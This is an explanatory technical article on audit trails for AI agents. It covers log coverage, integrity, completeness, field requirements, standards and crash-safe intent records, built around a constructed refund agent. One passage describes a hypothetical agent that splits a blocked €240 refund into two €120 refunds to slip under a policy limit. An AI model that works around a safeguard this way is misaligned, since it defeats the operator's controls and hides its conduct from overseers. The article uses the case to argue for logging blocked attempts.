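# Audit logging for AI agents: verifying that errors and halts are recorded

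## What an agent audit trail is and who writes it

An audit trail is a record that people keep so that someone who was not present can later work out and check what happened in a system. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the fullest definition under *audit trail* is a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation, from its start to its result. The first definition under *audit log* requires only a chronological record of system activities over some period. A log can be any list of things a system wrote down, but it is an audit trail only if it is sufficient to reconstruct and examine what happened.

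An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can answer these questions with confidence for most deployed agent systems. This is more a position than a measurement, because their survey of public agent code counted security flaws in six open-source projects as a proxy for the quality of the records.

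The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, sends the model its instructions and carries out the actions the model requests. Each request is called a tool call. The agent log is the record of a run written by the agent or, more usually, its harness. The audit trail includes every record that helps reconstruct the agent's actions, so it can also contain a payment company's ledger or a mail server's delivery records.

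### A constructed example

Take a constructed example, which will serve throughout. An online shop runs a customer-service agent that handles complaints overnight. The agent has six types of action: it can read a customer's record, issue a refund, send an email, write a file, delegate part of the job to another agent, and request approval from a human. It can also halt in six ways:

- **Turn cap:** the run reaches a maximum number of passes through its loop.
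- **Spending cap:** the cost of the run's model calls reaches a set amount.
- **Time limit:** the run has gone on too long.
- **Policy block:** a rule forbids the action that the model proposed, such as a refund above €200 without approval.
- **Human stop:** a member of staff orders the agent to stop.
- **Process crash:** the harness itself dies.

The first five are halt conditions, meaning rules that should stop or pause the agent. A crash is not a rule, and it is hard to log because the program that would have written the entry has stopped running. The policy block stops only a single action, and the run may continue.

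### One turn of the loop

A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her €40 back. The harness sends the model her message, along with the shop's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model then either produces a final reply or requests a tool call, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Here it requests a €40 refund. The request is only text, so no money has moved yet.

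Next the harness checks the request. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents on its Claude models, a developer can list tools that run without asking permission and tools that never run. The developer can also attach hooks, functions that inspect, alter or block a call before it runs. If the check refuses the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries a different approach, so the next log entry may be a second attempt that looks harmless.

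If the check passes, the harness runs the tool, in this case sending the refund to the payment service. Whether the service answers or fails to, the harness adds whatever comes back to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's kit, the run ends with a result message, which includes a field showing whether the run succeeded, reached its turn or budget cap, or ended in an error.

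Anthropic calls one pass through this cycle a turn. Bolin uses the same word for everything from the user's message to the final reply, so one of his turns could contain hundreds of tool calls. Turn counts from two harnesses are comparable only if both use the word the same way. The turn cap in the example counts single passes. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent fixing failing tests would have stopped after reading the code and before editing it if the cap had been two.

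At each moment in the turn somebody could write a record, though not always the same somebody.

| Moment | Who could write a record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies | The model's provider; the harness | The tool call as the model proposed it |
| The harness checks the call | The harness; a separate approval system | The rule, the verdict, any human approver |
| Just before the tool runs | The harness | An intent record: what is about to happen, and on what authority |
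| The tool acts | The service behind the tool | What reached the outside world |
| The result returns | The harness | An outcome record: how the action ended |
| The run ends | The harness; the machine it runs on | Why the run stopped |

The harness appears in nearly every row. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the audit trail in all of them. They point out that because the harness has to call the model and act on its environment, an outsider can also keep a record at those two points.

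A developer who adds logging through hooks also has to choose the right ones. As of October 2025, Anthropic's documentation describes one hook that runs before the harness processes a tool call and another that runs immediately after a tool "completes successfully". Logging only from the second hook records every refund that went through but omits those that failed.

### Audit trails, traces and debugging logs

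Developers already collect a lot of data about agents as they run, and much of it looks like an audit trail. Each kind of data is used to answer a different question.

People use a debugging log to find out why a program misbehaved. The reader is usually a developer who can rerun the program with more logging, so a missing line causes little harm beyond a delay.

Engineers use performance traces to see where time went and whether a service is healthy. A trace follows one request through a system as a set of timed steps, or spans, and engineers often keep only a sample. In an example from Grafana Labs' *Sampling*, a service that receives 100 requests a second, with a sample rate of 10%, sends on 10 spans a second. Grafana Labs acknowledges that sampled data is incomplete, but a sample is enough to measure average performance. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for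 such data, describes "head sampling", in which the software decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible and without inspecting all of it, so the decision can come before anyone knows how the request ended. At a 10% sample rate, the trace of a single failed refund has a 90% chance of being discarded. With tail sampling, the software decides later and can favour failures, but it still deliberately discards data.

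An audit trail records what an agent did on a particular occasion, on whose authority and with what result. Its reader cannot rerun the events to check them, because repeating a refund, for example, would pay the customer twice. The reader may also have reason to distrust whoever kept the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses this possible distrust to distinguish audit trails from the usual monitoring tools, which help cooperative operators debug but assume that the operator can change the logs and that a single party both produces and reads them.

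The difference affects searches too. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a synthetic incident and searched its records for one policy check. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a lookup on a dedicated field returned only the correct entry. They also devised the queries, and they warn against generalising from the result.

Nothing prevents a company from building its audit trail on the same software as its traces, provided that nobody samples it. Volume is a weak excuse for sampling a single agent. By the estimate of Nian and colleagues, a model takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so an agent that makes one call at a time makes at most about 3,600 an hour, against 360,000 requests for Grafana's service. (A company with thousands of agents gets the volume back.)

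### Coverage, fidelity, integrity and completeness

Suppose the kettle refund went as follows, and each log entry should have four fields: the action, its arguments, its result and the time.

| What the agent did | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| Read the customer's record | All four fields |
| Tried to refund €40; the payment service timed out | Nothing |
| Tried again; the service confirmed | All four fields |
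| Emailed the customer | The action and the time only |

*Coverage* is the share of actions, outcomes or halts that left a record. Three of the four actions did, so coverage of actions is 75%. *Fidelity* is the share of the required fields that a record contains. Nian and colleagues average it over the recorded actions, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 83%. Because that average leaves out unrecorded actions, a worse log can score higher. Without the incomplete email entry, fidelity would rise to 100% while coverage fell to 50%. The two numbers therefore have to be reported together. Nian and colleagues give the opposite example, a log that shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. Such a log can reach full coverage with fidelity close to zero.

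*Integrity* is the property that nobody has changed the records since the harness wrote them. Nian and colleagues rank its strength in four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry carries a short digest computed from the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the links that follow. If the shop uses such a chain and it verifies, the log has integrity. But it lacks *completeness*, the property that every event that should have left a record did, because the first refund attempt is missing. The time-out meant only that no answer had arrived. If the payment service had paid that first refund, the customer now has €80, but the intact log shows only €40.

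Integrity and completeness failures are easy to confuse because both leave an entry missing. Deleting an entry after it was written damages integrity, and a hash chain can expose the deletion. If the entry was never written, the log is incomplete but the chain still verifies. Dai and colleagues tested this on a coding harness called aider. They added a hash chain over aider's own record, then made aider omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full recorder caught every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, but they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses the recorder produces no entry to protect. A log can also be complete but lack integrity, such as a plain text file that lists all four of the shop agent's actions and that any administrator can edit.

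The 75% figure can't be computed from the log alone, because the log shows three actions and the agent took four. The total has to come from another source. Nian and colleagues leave open the related problem of how to tell a phase of a run that never occurred from one that occurred but left no record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

### Where the gaps fall

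The records that matter most after an incident come from code that rarely runs. When a refund goes through, the harness writes a success entry, and a developer who reads the log now and then would soon spot a fault in it. The error path, the code that handles an action that fails, times out, is refused or needs a retry, runs far less often. The code behind the spending cap or the human stop may not run for months. If that code doesn't write to the log, nobody notices, because a log with no halt entries looks the same whether no halts occurred or none were recorded. An investigator needs those entries when the agent pays someone twice or keeps going after a stop order. Nian and colleagues list error paths, retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents among the things that are often missing from records or only weakly represented in them.

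How often records omit events depends on conditions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, or sends a call with an argument that the harness doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the saved records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. They found the gaps only because they kept a separate record outside the harness. Of the 365 unaltered records in their study, which came from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nothing in the files distinguished those 33 from the rest. Nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

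## What the trail must record

An auditor can notice a missing entry only by knowing which entries should exist and what each should contain. No adopted standard specifies this for AI agents yet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format detailed enough to try out on the refund agent. It is one author's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The second version, numbered 01, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Its gaps are worth studying along with its fields, because a company that designs its own format could easily leave the same gaps.

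### Fields in every record

Sharif requires twelve fields in every record.

| What the fields establish | Required fields |
|---|---|
| Which record this is, and when the event happened | Record number; timestamp |
| Which agent acted | Agent identifier; software version; trust level |
| Which run the event belongs to | Session number |
| What happened | Type of action; details for that type; outcome; whether the record dates from before, during or after the action |
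| Where the record sits in the log | Number of the previous record; hash of the previous record |

The trust level comes from another of Sharif's drafts and runs from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4. An organization that doesn't use that scheme would put L0 in every record and learn nothing from the field.

The outcome has five possible values: success, failure, timeout, denied (a policy or permission check blocked the action) and escalated (the action went to a human or a higher-authority agent). Its meaning depends on the timing field. "Success" means that the action completed if the record was written afterwards, but only that the action had permission to go ahead if the record was written beforehand. Someone who searches for successful refunds and ignores the timing field will count refunds that never happened. The timing field is also easy to get wrong. Sharif's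 own example marks the record of a payment agent's sanctions-list check as written beforehand, yet the record includes how long the check took (145 milliseconds).

None of the twelve fields identifies the person the agent was acting for. Sharif's fifteen optional fields can add the language model and any human who overrode the agent, but not the customer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes every tool call by seven elements, the first of which is the chain of people and agents whose authority the call uses. The others include the operation, its target and its argument. For the shop, this means every record should include the number of the complaint the agent was handling. Sharif's format has room for this number among the details of each action but does not require it.

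### Fields for each type of event

Sharif defines seven types of action: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle event. A refusal has no type of its own. The last column of the table below is a judgement about what the shop's auditor would need. Sharif omits those items or makes them optional.

| Event | Example in the shop | Details Sharif requires | What the auditor also needs |
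|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The agent requests a €40 refund | Tool name; hash of the arguments | Amount; order number |
| Response | The payment service confirms | Tool name; hash of the response; number of the call | The service's own payment reference |
| Decision | The harness allows the refund | Kind of decision | The action concerned; the rule and its version |
| Refusal | The harness blocks a €240 refund | Kind of decision, with the outcome "denied" | The blocked action and its arguments; the reason |
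| Delegation | Another agent takes over a delivery query | The other agent's identifier and trust level; hash of the task | The other agent's session number; the result |
| Escalation | The agent asks for approval | The reason; who received the request | What that person saw; the answer |
| Error | The payment service times out | Code; message; category; whether the agent can continue | Which call failed |
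| Lifecycle event | The run starts or ends | Name of the event | What caused it |

An error's category must be one of seven (transport, authentication, authorization, validation, timeout, internal or external), so an auditor can tell a network fault from a rejected password without parsing error messages. A harness may also add a hash of the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the error occurred.

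Refusals require much less detail. The harness must record a refused decision before anything runs, but it only has to give the kind of decision, such as "reject". The rule behind the refusal and the reasons for it are optional, though Sharif recommends including the reasons from trust level L2 upwards. A conforming record can therefore show that the harness rejected something without showing what. Sharif lists nine standard reasons, including a revoked identity and a sanctions match. None covers exceeding a spending limit, so the shop would have to define its own code for the €200 rule.

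Recording a blocked attempt matters when the agent tries again. Suppose a customer asks for a €240 refund, the harness blocks it, and the model then requests two refunds of €120, each below the limit. If the trail omits the blocked attempt, the later requests look like two ordinary refunds. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an email and the agent sends a modified version after a human approves it. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor can't tell a clean run from a retry that worked around the policy. In the refund example, the auditor needs the order number and amount of all three requests.

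An escalation record holds the request for approval, but Sharif defines no type for the human's answer. The closest match is the optional field for a human override, which holds an identifier for the person, a reason and the action that the agent would otherwise have taken. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a constructed case to show why approvals need more than these fields. A firm's agent may email an attachment to an outsider only if a person has first approved a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The firm's authorization server issues and logs these permissions. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no matching permission, so the email broke the policy. The shop's approval record should identify the approver and give the time, the order and the amount, so that an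 auditor can compare what the person approved with what the agent paid.

The list of delegation fields has a smaller fault. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, Sharif requires a separate session for each path and a reference to that session in the parent's delegation record, but the list has no field for that reference. Without the reference, an auditor may see a second agent's action and be unable to trace it back to the first agent.

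### A call that never returned

The first attempt to refund the kettle timed out, which is hard to record in any format. Sharif's format allows several ways to record it, and they give readers different impressions.

The most accurate option is a tool-call record with the outcome "timeout", which Sharif defines as an action that exceeded its time budget. This leaves open whether the customer got the money. The harness could instead write an error record in the timeout category, but the required error fields include neither the tool nor the number of the failed call, so a reader would have to infer which call failed from the order of the records. A response record would identify the call, because it must give the number of the call it answers. But it must also contain a hash of the response, and here there was no response.

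The most misleading version contains only a record from before the call, with the outcome "success" because the refund had permission to go ahead. The missing response doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, because Sharif doesn't require a response record for every call, and the £500 payment in the draft's worked example has none. For high-risk systems, Sharif does expect a record both before and after any action that moves money. However, Sharif's eight checks for a program that validates these logs don't include matching calls with responses, or records from before an action with records from after it.

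If the harness crashes while waiting, it must add an error record about the gap once it resumes. If it never resumes, a monitoring system should close the session with the outcome "failure". That outcome describes the session. An auditor who mistook it for a failed refund could approve a second payment to a customer who has already been refunded.

None of the five outcomes means "unknown", so the shop can record "timeout" instead, along with the number of the call and a request number that the payment service also stores. Someone can then find out from the service what happened and add the answer to the trail as a new record.

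### When a field is missing

A trail can include every event and still lack the information an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues express this as a proposition about structural policies, their term for rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a log against such a rule can have three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to determine which.

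A rule can be checked from a log only if every field needed to decide it appears in the record of at least one step that could supply it. If a field is missing from all of those records, logging more events of the same kind won't help, because each new record will lack the same field. Later analysis can't help either if the missing value left no trace elsewhere in the log.

Suppose that the shop has four rules and logs every action, but with only the fields that Sharif requires.

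| Rule | What an auditor needs to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on the shop's list | Tool name | Decidable |
| Refund no more than €200 without approval | Amount; approval linked to the refund | Undecidable |
| Refund each order only once | Order number; whether each refund was paid | Undecidable |
| Email only the address in the customer's record | Recipient; address in the record | Undecidable |

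Nian and colleagues call the share of rules that can be decided from a log the structural policy decidability rate. Here it is 25%, although coverage of actions is 100%. Fidelity would also look acceptable. With the four fields used earlier (action, arguments, result and time), a log that lacks only the arguments has a fidelity of 75%, even though it can't be used to settle any question about money.

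Nian and colleagues say the proposition is not deep. It follows almost directly from what it means for a field to be required, so the hard part is listing the right fields for each rule. That list can depend on the case. If the log shows that a person approved a refund, the €200 rule was met whatever the amount, so the auditor doesn't need the amount. The auditor does need it for refunds without approval, which will be nearly all refunds in a shop that handles complaints overnight.

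The proposition also covers only fields that are missing from every relevant record. Suppose the log gives the amount of Monday's refund but omits Tuesday's. The proposition doesn't apply because the field appears in the log, but Monday's amount doesn't help judge Tuesday's refund. The shop therefore has to check the fields for each action separately. Zhao does this in the email case. One email has no reference to a permission, and the firm has lost the authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", because a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed.

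The first version of Sharif's own format had a gap of this kind, because it had no field for whether a record was written before or after the action. A log could follow the format and still give no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything, since the harness might have written the entry afterwards. Independent developers who had built software on that version pointed this out, and Sharif added the field in the second version.

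Some questions can't be answered from the trail even when every field is present. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against the agent disclosing information that could identify a customer. Someone has to interpret the text of an email to judge whether the agent broke that rule, and no fixed list of fields is sure to be enough.

### Whether to store the arguments

Three of the shop's four rules fail because the trail lacks the arguments, the values that set what a tool call does. To protect privacy, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and replaces a call's parameters with a hash, which is always the same for the same input. An audit trail with raw data for the refund agent would gather names, addresses and complaints in one place, and Sharif recommends keeping audit records for at least 6 months, or 12 for high-risk systems. EU data protection law requires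 companies to limit personal data to what they need and lets people ask for its deletion. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records take up only 10 to 20 megabytes, so storage space isn't the reason for leaving the arguments out.

Another IETF draft, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), has more standing because a working group has adopted it. It covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. According to Zhao, AIMS sets a minimum of seven fields for audit records, including the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao doesn't report a reason for the omission, but a likely one is that AIMS lets each company that uses it decide which rules an agent must follow, so a general minimum can't anticipate which arguments those rules will need.

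Auditors want the log to include each tool call's arguments, because a €4,000 refund is a very different finding from a €40 one. Zhao notes that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises developers to log these arguments. Zhao also suggests that the AIMS minimum could include the exact arguments that each approval covers. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool built by some of them, which checks an agent's calls before they run and records each call with its full arguments and output.

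A hash helps with some of the auditor's questions because it can show whether two things are identical. Another Internet-Draft at the IETF, on evidence of authorization, describes a pair of records. One commits to the exact request that had permission, and the other holds the digest of the request that the agent sent. If the digests differ, the agent sent something other than what the permission covered. In the kettle case, if the two refund requests were identical, their hashes would match and the auditor could see the repetition.

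A hash of a call's parameters can't show whether an amount is above €200, whether two refunds of €120 add up to a blocked €240, or whether an email address belongs to the customer. An auditor who gets the original request elsewhere can hash it and compare the results, but only if they arrange the data exactly as the harness did. Sharif specifies that arrangement for whole records but not for a call's parameters.

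Hashing also protects less than it seems to. There are only 20,000 possible refunds from €0.01 to €200.00, so someone who knows the other arguments can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. The calculation is impossible to reverse, as Sharif says of the hash of a record's full content, but that doesn't prevent guessing. Elsewhere the draft accepts that records can contain personal data "even in hashed form" and requires companies to respond to deletion requests for them within 30 days.

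The deletion procedure also erases the original outcome. A company replaces the deleted record with a stub that keeps its number, time and original type of action, but the stub is a lifecycle event with the outcome "success", whatever the original outcome was. If the kettle customer asked the shop to delete her data, the record of the timed-out refund would become a successful deletion, and a later count of time-outs would miss it.

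Even in Sharif's worked example, the record that approves the £500 payment includes the amount in plain text, in an optional field for an action's estimated cost. The recipient appears nowhere. The approval also has no hash of the payment's arguments, so nothing in it ties the decision to that particular transfer.

The shop can go through its rules and store in plain text only the values that a rule has to compare, add up or look up. For refunds, these are the amount, currency and order number. The rule about email addresses needs only an internal customer number and a field that shows whether the recipient matched the customer's record. The auditor then has to trust that the harness made that comparison correctly. The shop can keep the text of the email in a separate store with tighter access and put its hash in the trail to expose later changes. Zhao's example policy similarly records the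 recipient in plain text and the attachment as a hash.

Sharif allows such a separate store, linked by record number, for companies that keep raw data for debugging, but sets no retention period for it. If the shop deleted this data after a month, there would be nothing to compare the trail's hashes with. The order number can also be traced to a person, so the trail itself still needs limits on access and retention. Nian and colleagues list redaction, selective recording and cryptographic commitments as possible ways to reconcile privacy with detail, but don't establish which would preserve enough for an audit.

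### What law and standards require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify fields or mention errors, refusals or halts by name.

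Article 19 covers log retention by providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. Article 26 covers retention by deployers, the organisations that use the system. In the 2024 text, each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Different companies may therefore be responsible for the logs on a provider's servers and those on the deployer's own machines.

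These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act to postpone them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Union said it changed the rules partly because technical standards were late. An agent that handles complaints for a shop probably falls outside both groups, but one that sorts job applications probably falls within the first.

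Sharif's draft is an unreliable guide to these rules. It appeared almost four weeks after the amending regulation but still gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. It places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It also presents the minimum list for biometric systems as applying to every high-risk system, so a company that used the draft's compliance checklist could prepare for the wrong requirements.

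Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Sharif gives it a different title and describes it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The European counterpart is prEN 18229-1, whose scope also includes logging. In June, Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* that both serve Article 12 and that neither was final. By September, according to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 was still at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

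NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply and many companies adopt voluntarily, has three controls that directly concern what an audit trail contains. These controls predate today's AI agents but are easy to apply to them.

- **AU-2, event logging:** the organisation decides which types of event to log, explains why they are enough for investigating incidents afterwards, and reviews the choice periodically.
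- **AU-3, content of audit records:** each record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or objects involved.
- **AU-12, audit record generation:** the system must actually produce records for the chosen types of event, with the content that AU-3 requires.

A refund record with only Sharif's required fields satisfies most of AU-3 but not its identity requirement, because it contains neither the customer nor the order. An optional enhancement to AU-3 addresses the privacy problem by requiring the organisation to limit personal data in its logs to elements chosen in a privacy risk assessment. AU-2 and AU-12 separate the decision to log an event from evidence that the system logs it. The shop could satisfy AU-2 by listing failed refunds among its event types and explaining the choice well, but it would still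 fail AU-12 if the code that handles a payment time-out never writes an entry.

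## How a record is written, and what the log alone can show

### From event to storage

A record goes through five steps between an event and permanent storage, and a failure at any of them can lose it.

| Step | What happens | What a failure loses |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Logging code notices that an action is about to start or has ended | Every action that takes a path without that code |
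| Construction | The code fills in the fields and converts them to text | One record, or some of its fields |
| Buffering | The record waits in the program's memory | Every waiting record, if the program dies |
| Export | The program sends a batch of records to another program or machine | The whole batch |
| Durable write | The storage system saves the records to disk | The latest records, if the power fails first |

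OpenTelemetry's tracing libraries provide the middle three steps for a harness that uses them. Their specification, *Tracing SDK*, lets a span leave the program only after it has ended. A "simple" processor passes on each finished span immediately. A "batching" processor queues finished spans and by default sends them every five seconds, or sooner if 512 are waiting. The queue holds 2,048 spans, and the processor drops any that arrive when the queue is full.

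A normal shutdown exports whatever is still in the queue. If the operating system kills the process, that export never runs and the queue is lost with the process's memory, so the log is missing the agent's last few actions, which an investigator would want most. The shop's agent makes at most about one tool call a second, so five seconds of spans would be about five actions. The loss can be larger, because the processor waits for one export to finish before it starts the next, and an export can run for 30 seconds before it times out. The action in progress when the process crashed is also missing, because its span hadn't ended.

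Two other defaults can remove records before they reach the queue. The library keeps every trace that starts in the agent, but if another service started the trace, the library follows that service's sampling decision. Suppose the shop's website samples 10% of its requests and passes complaints to the agent within the same traces. The agent's spans will be missing for the other 90%, although nobody turned on sampling in the agent. The library may also discard events attached to a span after the first 128. A harness that logged a whole run as one span, with an event for each tool call, could lose the record of every call after the 128th, with only a single warning.

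Exported spans often go to a Collector, a separate OpenTelemetry program that forwards them to storage. If the storage is unreachable, the Collector queues the data in memory and by default retries for up to five minutes before it drops the oldest, according to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*. In an hour-long outage overnight, the shop would lose most of that hour's records. If the Collector crashes, it loses the whole in-memory queue. The shop can prevent that by turning on a write-ahead log, which saves the queue to disk before the Collector tries to send it. The retry limit still applies, and the write-ahead log doesn't protect records that were still in the harness's memory.

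Even a completed write may not be permanent. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before saving it to disk. The data survives a crash of the program but not a power failure, unless the program asks for an immediate save and waits for it. Waiting makes each write slower. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing an audit record took a median of 39 to 56 microseconds in a test program that kept its log in memory, and 6.34 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long, in a working product that wrote to a database. However, the two systems differ, and the second figure comes from only 20 writes.

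Some designs don't wait for a record to reach storage. The system in *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) adds less than a millisecond to a local tool call, but it writes its audit log in the background through a buffer, so an action can finish before its record is safely stored. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that keeps about 30,000 hash-chained records in a memory buffer and moves the oldest to storage once the buffer is full. A power failure just before the buffer fills could erase all of them.

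Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends a locked storage mode that makes stored records immutable. The lock can't recover a record that the harness lost before it reached storage.

### Intent and outcome records

A harness can limit the information lost in a crash by writing an intent record before each action and an outcome record after it. Suppose the harness crashes on another night while it waits for the payment service. After the restart, the log contains these records:

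| Entry | Time | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 02:14:05 | Intent | Read the customer's record; permitted |
| 42 | 02:14:05 | Outcome of 41 | Success |
| 43 | 02:14:09 | Intent | Refund €40 on order 7731; permitted, below the €200 limit; request number R-0093 |
| 44 | 02:19:30 | Error | Harness restarted; records after entry 43 may be missing |

Entry 43 proves that the harness checked and authorised the refund, but not that the refund ran. The harness may have crashed before sending the request, or the network may have lost it. The payment service may also have refused the refund, or paid it and replied after the harness crashed. If the harness wrote only outcome records, the log would go straight from entry 42 to entry 44, and a reader would not know that a refund had been authorised.

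As with the timed-out kettle refund, the harness or a member of staff can look up the request number with the payment service. The harness generated R-0093 before the call, saved it in the intent record and sent it with the refund. If the service has a record of paying or refusing the refund, the outcome is known. If it has no record of the number, the refund probably didn't happen, although a delayed request could still arrive. If the service treats a repeated request number as the same request, as some do, the harness can send R-0093 again and the customer will get at most one refund.

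The harness has to generate the number itself, because the payment service sends its own reference in the reply, which is missing here. The same method works for email if the harness sets the message's identifier and the mail server logs it. If a tool offers no such lookup, someone has to find out another way, such as by asking the customer.

All of this depends on the harness confirming that the intent record is on disk before it sends the refund request. Otherwise, a crash can erase the record of a refund that was sent. If the harness always follows this order, a missing intent record means that it never sent the refund through its normal path.

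An OpenTelemetry span can't serve as the intent record for the action it measures, because the program exports it only after the action ends. A harness could open and close a separate, very short span before the call. ai-tool-guard is a library that checks agents' tool calls against rules. The example code in its documentation, *Complete Audit Trail*, creates such a span for each decision, but doesn't wait for confirmation that the span reached storage.

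Sharif's draft requires an intent record only in certain cases.

| Event | Ordinary system | High-risk system under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or escalated decision; refused delegation | Record beforehand | Record beforehand |
| Permitted action that moves money or changes something outside the agent | A later record is enough | Records before and after |
| Permitted delegation | A later record is enough | Records before and after |
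| Other permitted actions | A later record is enough | A later record is enough |

The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, so the draft would require the harness to record a blocked €240 refund beforehand but let it pay a €40 refund before recording it. Sharif is concerned with proving enforcement. Crashes are a separate reason to keep intent records, mainly for permitted actions, because a blocked refund has no effect outside the agent.

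The timestamps in Sharif's draft don't show whether the harness wrote an intent record before the action ran, because they give the time of the event, not the time of writing. An optional stamp from an outside time authority would help, but it would add an estimated 50 to 200 milliseconds per record. The draft also lets the harness batch records and compute their hashes later for agents that take more than 1,000 actions a second, so an intent record could still be in memory when its action runs.

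### Where to intercept an action

A developer can put the logging code inside each tool, in a wrapper around the tools, or in a gateway that all calls pass through.

The code inside a tool has access to the most detail. The shop's refund function, for instance, has the payment service's reference and the exact error message. But each tool's developer has to add logging to every path through it, and developers do this inconsistently. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files. It had a central component for reporting events, yet 68 files in 19 of its 29 modules bypassed that component and wrote log messages directly. An auditor who read only the central component's output would miss those messages.

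Yu's remedy is a wrapper, a single piece of logging code that a developer attaches to each tool function. It has one hook that runs before the function, one that runs after it succeeds and one that runs after an error. Every tool then records successes and failures in the same format. The developer still has to attach the wrapper to each new tool, and the wrapper stops when the harness crashes because it runs inside the harness. Yu recommends running authorization checks and rate limits first and the audit wrapper last. If an earlier check rejects a call, the audit hooks may never run, so that check has to write its own record.

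A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. It can record refusals and failures for every tool in one place. It also keeps running when the harness crashes, so in the example above it could have recorded the payment service's late reply. But a gateway can record only the requests and responses that pass through it. If the agent writes a file on the harness's own machine, the gateway may record nothing.

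Even a check in the middle of a system can miss calls. In the product that *Persona-Execution Separation* describes, only one part of the program used the approval check. Tool calls inside scripted workflows never went through it, so a log kept at that check would have omitted all of them. *ElephantBroker* (2026) uses several interception points for this reason. A hook inspects each tool call before it runs, and a proxy between the agent and the model looks for tool-call requests that bypass the hook.

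Tests of Aegis, a tool that some of Nian's co-authors built, give an idea of how much delay interception adds. Code in the agent's framework extracts the arguments of each call and sends them over HTTP to a separate service. The service scans them for signs of risk, applies the policy, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls at or below 14.7 and 99% at or below 23.1. Even if the model takes only a second to reply, the median delay adds less than 1% to the wait. In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

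These figures show that one gateway was fast enough for one agent making consecutive calls, but they reveal little about how Aegis would perform with hundreds of agents at once. Nian and colleagues list extraction, the HTTP round trip, classification and policy evaluation as parts of the delay. They don't list saving the record to disk, so the measured delay may not include it. They also don't compare Aegis's log with the calls that the agents made, so the test doesn't show whether Aegis recorded every call.

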